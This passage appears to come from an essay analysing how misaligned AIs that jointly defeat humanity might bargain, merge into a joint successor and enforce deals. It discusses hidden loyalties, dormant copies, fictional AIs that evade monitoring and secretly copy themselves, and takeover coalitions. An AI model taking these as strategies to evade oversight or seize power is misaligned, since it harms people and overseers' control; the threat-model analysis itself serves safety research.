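A could also cheat without planning to fight, by hiding some factories, collecting its full half of the successor's resources, and spending the hidden wealth on its own goals. To deter this, the parties could build the successor to penalize any party whose hidden reserve it found by reducing that party's bargaining weight. If the successor had an even chance of finding the reserve, the penalty would have to be larger than A's gain from hiding it. The penalty would also have to require clear proof, because otherwise B could hide some factories of its own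 and leave evidence that they were A's.

### Shutting down the parents

In the last step of the four-step plan, both parents switch themselves off. A critic noticed that each would want the other to go first. If one parent delays by a minute and the successor still depends on it for electricity or repairs, that parent may be able to take everything.

The parents could avoid a race by shutting down only after the successor can run and defend itself without them. A would then gain little by delaying, since it would no longer have the means to fight. The parents could also have the successor switch them both off. It would need to be strong enough to do so if they resisted, and its goals would need to be reliable enough that it would treat both alike.

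Another contributor thinks the parents don't need to shut down, because the successor would cooperate with both sides more effectively and outcompete them. That may be true of a parent that has handed over everything, but the argument is weaker if a parent has planted a hidden loyalty in the successor. A dormant copy of A that knew the secret message could wait until B was gone and then take control of the successor without needing an army. The copy and the loyalty are much more useful together than alone, so B would be safer if it could rule out either one.

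B is unlikely to be certain of either. A copy of A could sit unnoticed on a disk for years. The parents might therefore instruct the successor to ignore all messages that claim to come from them, and to treat any surviving copy as an intruder. This would also prevent an honest parent from returning to correct a mistake.

### How Agent-4 and Deep-1 make a deal

Steven Veld's story for the AI Futures Project is the fullest published illustration of AIs making and enforcing such a deal. Like *AI 2027*, it is fiction. Such scenarios can show what assumptions a plan needs in order to work, but they are not evidence that the plan would work or that real AIs would try it.

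In Veld's story, Agent-4 expects its American developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It can do this because it handles much of the company's security. The copy goes to DeepCent, a Chinese company whose own AI, Deep-1, already runs it in practice. DeepCent tells Deep-1 to learn what it can from the copy. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, gets around the company's monitoring to form an alliance with Agent-4.

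Their merger at DeepCent has none of the safeguards of a joint successor, since the two share an organisation but not a goal. Agent-4 also delivers its side of the deal first, by teaching Deep-1 better algorithms, which it can't take back. Within weeks Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable as Agent-4. DeepCent then freezes its copies of Agent-4 because it fears sabotage. Agent-4 survives by secretly sending copies of itself to computers around the world, as an AI trying to cheat during a handover would.

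By December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 have gained access to many countries' weapons, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They offer to divide outer space with Elara-3, an American AI that mostly shares its developers' goals. Deep-2 would get 50%, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 would get 25% each.

Veld explains that Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Agent-4 was stronger when they met, but it gave away its main advantage before settling its share. A party that contributes secret methods to a joint design runs the same risk.

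Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, yet together they get a larger share than their strength would suggest. Elara-3 accepts because it dislikes risk and wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. These motives would have to be very strong. If utilities were linear and Agent-4 and Deep-2 had a 10% chance of winning, the Nash solution would give them 75% only if the harm of war to Elara-3's side outweighed the value it placed on all of outer space.

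### Consensus-1 as a police force

The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the division of space. Its public task is to police an arms-control treaty between governments, and only the highest levels of the American government know about its other task. Veld compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because it stops their neighbours from robbing them.

Consensus-1 needs most of the world's AI chips, because otherwise a party could use the remaining chips to build something stronger. It also needs chips that can run only Consensus-1. A still has physical possession of its data centre after giving it away, and these chips would prevent A from using it for anything else.

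Factories take nearly a year to make these chips. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. On the remaining machines they cut the high-speed cables between chips, which makes it impossible to train new AIs. They hope that hidden computers account for less than 5% of the total. The United States uses mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its biological weapons. The economy suffers badly, and some people talk of abandoning the treaty.

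The measures become less crude as the year goes on. Tamper-resistant devices let auditors confirm that servers aren't training AIs, so the cables can go back in. The first of the new chips arrive by spring, and by the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

The AIs still have some doubt about Consensus-1's goals, but by then they can do little more about it. They are still around to correct any flaw, but they might not be able to overpower Consensus-1 once it controls most of the chips. In the story, the design works and each AI gets its share.

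For this to happen, three AIs that distrust each other must write a division of space into a new AI's goals within a few months. None of them must plant a hidden loyalty in it or hide enough hardware to change the outcome. The new chips must be unable to run anything else, and governments must tolerate a year of economic pain. Veld adds that the inspection measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

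Veld also tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both had problems. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and doesn't know whether he kept returning to it because he lacked imagination or because it reflects something real.

### Consensus-1 as an heir

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American company doesn't slow down, Agent-5 and a Chinese AI build a joint successor called Consensus-1. Both builders are far more capable than the AIs in Veld's story.

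| | *AI 2027*'s race ending | Veld's story |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 |
| Public purpose | To help America, China and everyone else to flourish | To police an arms-control treaty |
| Hidden purpose | To pursue a compromise between its makers' goals | To enforce the makers' division of space |
| What happens to the makers | Consensus-1 replaces them | They survive with their own goals |
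| Main safeguard | Both sides design the program and its hardware, and monitors watch the replacement | New chips that can run only Consensus-1 |

The procedure in *AI 2027* follows the four steps fairly closely. The two AIs agree on terms in 2028, and in 2029 they design the successor and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, America replaces Agent-5 on all its chips with Consensus-1, and China does the same with its own AI.

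The narrative covers the handover in a few sentences, and no one in it hides a loyalty in the successor or keeps back a copy. It can be this brief because the hardest part is already done. By late 2027 Agent-4 has learned to understand its own network and has rewritten much of it as readable code to create Agent-5. An AI that can do this can presumably also read and write a successor's goals.

Even so, the result depends on two design steps. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of protecting Agent-4, and Agent-5 then builds its share of the compromise into Consensus-1. If each step independently had a 10% chance of distorting Agent-4's goals, the chance of at least one distortion would be 19%. In the story, both steps preserve Agent-4's goals, and Consensus-1 covers the Earth with the laboratories and data centres that Agent-4 would have wanted.

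Veld's AIs have to make their deal before they can read minds this well, so they depend much more on hardware and inspections.

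## When the deal can be made, and who is party to it

A and B could most easily lock their programs or build a successor after they had defeated humanity, when nobody could interrupt them. But B needs A's commitment before then, because a deal struck before the victory would split the prize 50-50 and one struck afterwards would split it 80-20. This suggests an argument that the mechanisms would always come too late:

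1. B will wait for the victory only if something already binds A to give B an acceptable share.
2. To bind itself, A must control hardware that people can't inspect or take back, and must be able to change or lock its own program.
3. A can do neither until humans have lost.

If all three premises hold, B attacks early or never joins the coalition, however good the technology later becomes.

### When B can afford to wait

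B can wait without a commitment in advance if the victory would raise A's chance of winning a fight between them to no more than 0.6, because a deal struck afterwards would still give B at least the 40 it could expect from attacking early. If A let B keep everything saved by not fighting, the limit would be 0.7. B may also wait if an early attack would alert the humans the allies are trying to defeat. Suppose humans would shut down both A and B with probability *r* if the two fought now. B's value for attacking early then falls from 40 to 50(1 − *r*) − 10. When *r* is 0.4, this is 20, which is what B would get from a binding deal after the victory. If *r* is higher, B does better to wait and accept the 20. The argument for committing in advance is therefore strongest late in the campaign, when humans can no longer shut the allies down for fighting each other but the victory hasn't yet made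 A stronger.

B might also wait if neither ally knew which of them victory would favour. If each thought it was equally likely to get the 80 or the 20, each would expect 50 from a later deal and only 40 from an early attack. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that this kind of ignorance makes agreement easier. Torges is referring to the companies that develop AI, which can't foresee whom a particular arrangement would benefit but know they want to avoid a catastrophe. More far-sighted AIs would see what each option was worth to them and compete over the difference.

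Not knowing which of them will come out ahead protects A and B only until they find out. Once B learns that A will come out ahead, B's expected share of a later deal drops from 50 to 20, which gives B a reason to attack. The allies would have to make a binding deal before they found out, which might be long before they were able to make one.

### What the allies can do while people control them

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) describes misaligned AIs, before any victory, as controlled by people who could modify them or shut them down at any time. A promise that an AI makes in March is worth little in June if its developers retrain it in April.

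But people may lose control of some hardware well before they lose a war, especially if they have put an AI in charge of their security. The allies also don't need to finish a merger before they win. Three partial remedies would let them do less in advance.

A and B could commit now to building a joint successor after the victory, with equal bargaining weights. When the time came, A would rather renegotiate, because a new deal would give it 80. The promise is therefore a conditional commitment, and something must stop A from changing the program that contains it. The advantage is that B has to check only one short program while people are still watching, and the allies can design the successor later. The program would also have to specify what happens if they can't agree on a design, because otherwise A could stall.

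A and B could limit the risk of betrayal by sharing power in steps. Suppose A's advantage would come from capturing six data centres, each of which raises its chance of winning by 0.05. A could give B half of each one before they captured the next, which would keep them equal. If A kept a whole data centre for itself, its chance would rise only to 0.55. B could then stop helping and still expect 35 from a fight, instead of 40. The campaign would have to be slow enough to pause after each capture, so this wouldn't work for a takeover that lasted one night. Every pause also gives people time to notice what is happening.

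A and B could mix their systems from the start, running copies of both side by side in every captured data centre, so that victory would strengthen both. In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-1 mix in this way without sharing a goal. But whichever AI controlled a building's power supply, or the software that assigns work to its chips, might be able to remove the other's copies all at once.

Torges suggests that developers could build a single joint system instead of two rivals. One reason is that AIs trained separately may have different ideas of a fair offer. Torges compares them to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Two AIs with such different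 standards could both bargain in good faith and still end up fighting. They could try to agree on a common standard first, but each standard would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over that too.

### Does the ability to coordinate grow gradually?

Barnett argues that AIs will gradually become better at coordinating. Today's AIs can't merge, and he expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do. So while people were still in charge, they would not have to deal with flawlessly coordinated AIs. They would also see power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme.

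If Barnett is right, the timing argument becomes stronger, because a coalition that won at that stage would have only slightly better ways to bind its members than the human alliances that broke up after their victories had.

Critics reply that gradual progress could still end with AIs acting as one agent, and that AIs don't need perfect coordination to be dangerous. Barnett can accept both points, since his claim is about the order of events. A better reply is that some of the change cannot happen gradually. A developer can run millions of copies of one AI with the same goals, which no human organisation has ever done with people.

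Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a tiny rise in transparency could switch whole populations from defection to cooperation. People watching for a slow concentration of power might see very little until AIs crossed such a threshold.

### Conquerors who fought each other

Even if the allies can't settle the division, their quarrel might not save people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. He points to three conquerors who succeeded despite conflicts with their own countrymen. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors and had to defeat an army they sent to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors in the middle of conquering Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean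 for Portugal, took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

Some readers objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and after reading several histories he stood by his account. Another example in the discussion is Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s but modernised its economy and army without being conquered. Japan had decades to learn from its rivals, though, and people facing AIs might not have that long.

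We can't tell from three successful conquests how often infighting ruins a conquest, because the sample leaves out the failures. But they do show that a target isn't necessarily safe just because its attackers haven't agreed how to divide the spoils. The Balkan alliance is another example, since its members fell out only after they had beaten the Ottoman Empire.

The conquistadors also won partly by recruiting local factions against each other. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to do the same to them, and guesses that the conquistadors had more experience with such diplomacy. People might try the same tactic with B. If B expects only 20 after the victory, they could offer it 30 to change sides. B would have to believe that they would keep their promise, so people would face a commitment problem too.

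### Three allies and a race to merge

A coalition of three has a difficulty that two allies don't, because two members can join forces against the third. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and any two of them can seize the whole prize of 100 from the other without loss. However they divide it, at least one of them gets a share, and the other two can both gain by seizing that share and splitting it.

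| Current shares of A, B and C | Who overturns them | New shares |
|---|---|---|
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | A and B | 50, 50, 0 |
| 50, 50, 0 | A and C | 60, 0, 40 |
| 60, 0, 40 | B and C | 0, 50, 50 |
| 0, 50, 50 | A and B | 40, 60, 0 |

The sequence can go on forever. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core, meaning that for every possible division, some group could do better by itself. Fighting can restore stability if it causes large enough losses. In an even split, any two parties together hold two thirds of the prize, so they will leave the third party alone only if attacking it would cause them losses equal to at least a third of the prize.

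Mistrust can also hold three parties together. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, found that when a simple majority of power decides, coalitions of three can be self-enforcing but coalitions of two generally can't. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. A and B could eliminate C together, but B could then eliminate A, so A refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason.

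Binding mergers would remove this protection. If A and B could merge irrevocably, A would no longer have to fear B, and the two could eliminate C. C couldn't win A back with a better offer. The technology that solves the commitment problem for two allies would therefore make three allies race to merge first, with the winners getting 50 each and the loser getting nothing.

A race leaves little time for checking. Suppose A could merge with B today after a hasty inspection, at a 20% risk that B has rigged the successor and A will get nothing. Merging now is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to A. If a thorough inspection would remove the risk but give C an even chance of reaching B first, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 50 = 25.

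Economists have found similar pressures among firms. *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices* (Fridolfsson and Stennek, 2005) shows that two firms may merge even though it lowers their profits, because each fears that the other would otherwise merge with a rival. In *Eat or Be Eaten*, Gorton, Kahl and Rosen (2005) model managers who buy other firms to make their own too large for anyone to buy. In their model, a new technology that might make mergers profitable later can set off a wave of unprofitable ones now. AIs that expected reliable merging to become possible soon might have the same reason to merge too early.

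All three AIs could try to avoid the race by signing an agreement together. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) gives some grounds for hope. In its model, parties sign binding agreements in stages, and the members of each new agreement share whatever it adds to their total. Once an agreement covers everyone, nobody dissolves it, and three parties always reach one.

However, the model assumes that every wider agreement creates something to share. In the example above, A and B gain nothing by including C. If seizing C's share would cost them 10, they could merge first, count on 90, and then invite C to join, which would save the 10. If C got half of that saving, it would have 5, and A and B would have 47.5 each. All three would then be in the agreement, but the first merger would have mostly set the terms, so each would still want to be part of that merger.

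Heitzig leaves open whether four or more parties might form and break partial agreements forever. Fast negotiation makes this harder to rule out. Parties that can exchange offers within seconds, as automated negotiators might, lose almost nothing by delaying, so they can hold out for a better share.

### When one ally is much more intelligent

An AI may be unable to check anything a much more intelligent AI proposes. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about people. If an AI invited people to oversee the creation of a new AI that both sides could trust, they probably couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

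B might build a chain of helpers, each slightly more intelligent than the last, with each one checking the next until the last could check A. In a 2024 short post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett proposed that people could align very capable AIs with such a chain, because judging an action is usually easier than producing it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if so, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a series of models in between. Researchers had tried such chains, and he said they helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Greenblatt thought a chain might be more likely to work if every helper were already aligned and reasoned carefully about what its overseers would want. To use that kind of chain, B would have to be able to build such helpers.

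B would be safer accepting only terms it can verify without understanding A. It can count idle data centres, check a short proof with a simple program, or demand hardware in advance. This favours a fixed division of property over a joint successor, even though a successor might produce more for both. A has a reason to help B, since B's fear could lead to a fight. But A's explanations of why a design is safe are little use if B can't tell good ones from bad.

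A large enough gap may leave A with no need for a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds against a rival if preparing the attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. In one example, the average lag is 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, all in the same unit of time, and the leader almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability that it ends up alone is about 0.003. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, so it can help estimate when a rival would survive long enough to bargain, but not whether the two would reach a deal.

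### Would the AIs' laws protect people?

Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care less about what robots want than about whether robots obey the law. Someone choosing a country to retire to mostly wants not to be robbed, and cares less about what the inhabitants value. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live well on what they own, even after their skills become worthless. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that strangers need only be similar enough to us to use methods such as trade, contracts and treaties.

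Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge their utility functions won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect people. So trying to preserve our legal institutions for their use would probably be futile.

This reply works best for mutual rewriting and joint successors, because AIs with a single shared goal have no property disputes to settle. Conditional commitments and treaty-enforcing AIs leave separate owners in place, so something like property law would survive. But that law might protect only AIs. As *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out, nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from other people. AIs could respect each other's property and take ours without inconsistency. A lecture at Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*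 (2024), adds that law is valuable to people partly because they are biased, can process only so much information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

Defenders of Hanson's view reply that AIs will become obsolete too, as newer models overtake them. An AI that helped rob people would set a precedent for robbing obsolete owners, and might later be robbed itself. This gives AIs a reason to protect people if new and independent AIs keep appearing, but a joint successor that prevented any rival from arising would not have that reason.

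Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that without such rights, people and misaligned AIs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other. Rights would let the two sides make many small trades, whose long-run value would make peace the better choice for both.

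In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of its two authors imagined an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Such an AI might pay people to maintain its servers even if it were better than them at every task, because it would rather use its computing power to find primes. A critic answered that AIs could cheaply create new workers for any task, and that a misaligned AI would respect human property only until it was strong enough not to.

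The proposal affects the timing argument in two opposite ways. Enforceable rights would make an offer from humans to B more credible and give both AIs something to lose by rebelling. But AIs that owned data centres would also have their own hardware before any victory, and A and B need such hardware to bind themselves to each other.

### Could an AI that people can correct join a merger?

Some researchers want to keep AIs under human control by making them corrigible, meaning that people can shut down or change them and any successors they build. Dai also argues that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or with one that answers to different people.

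The difficulty is deciding who could correct the joint successor. If A's overseers could change it, they could take away B's share whenever they chose. If nobody could change it, A would have helped create a powerful AI outside its overseers' control, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do. A also can't promise anything its overseers might overrule, so the deal would have to bind them too.

A and B might avoid the problem by dividing their property instead of merging. A's overseers could then correct only what ran on A's share. They would still need to commit not to order an attack on B.

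This would benefit people if it kept their AIs out of coalitions against them. But when other AIs are racing to merge, they may exclude a corrigible AI. Dai concludes that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

### A share for humans

People might get a share of the spoils if one of the parties to the deal is aligned with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may also gain influence as junior members of a coalition. They tentatively consider it safer for many AIs to survive, unless the AIs fight long wars in which people become casualties.

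If the AIs divided everything in proportion to strength, people could expect about a tenth of it. Most people would surely prefer this to a one-in-ten chance of getting everything, because a tenth of the resources in space would far exceed their needs. But the misaligned nine-tenths of the AIs might not agree. Just as two equal AIs can exclude a third, they could merge among themselves and offer the aligned tenth only as much as they would lose by fighting it.

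Even an agreed 10% might shrink, depending on how the AIs combined their goals. If they built a successor that maximised a weighted average of linear utilities, with a bargaining weight of 0.1 on human goals, people would get nothing. If people instead valued *x* units out of 100 at 10√*x*, so that each extra unit mattered less, while the other AIs' utilities remained linear, the successor would give people about 0.3 units. This might still be an immense amount of space and energy, but it is about a thirtieth of the agreed share.

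An aligned AI would therefore do better to insist on a fixed division that permanently set aside 10 units for people. It would have to insist while it could still do serious damage in a fight, so it would need a binding deal before the power shift as much as B does.
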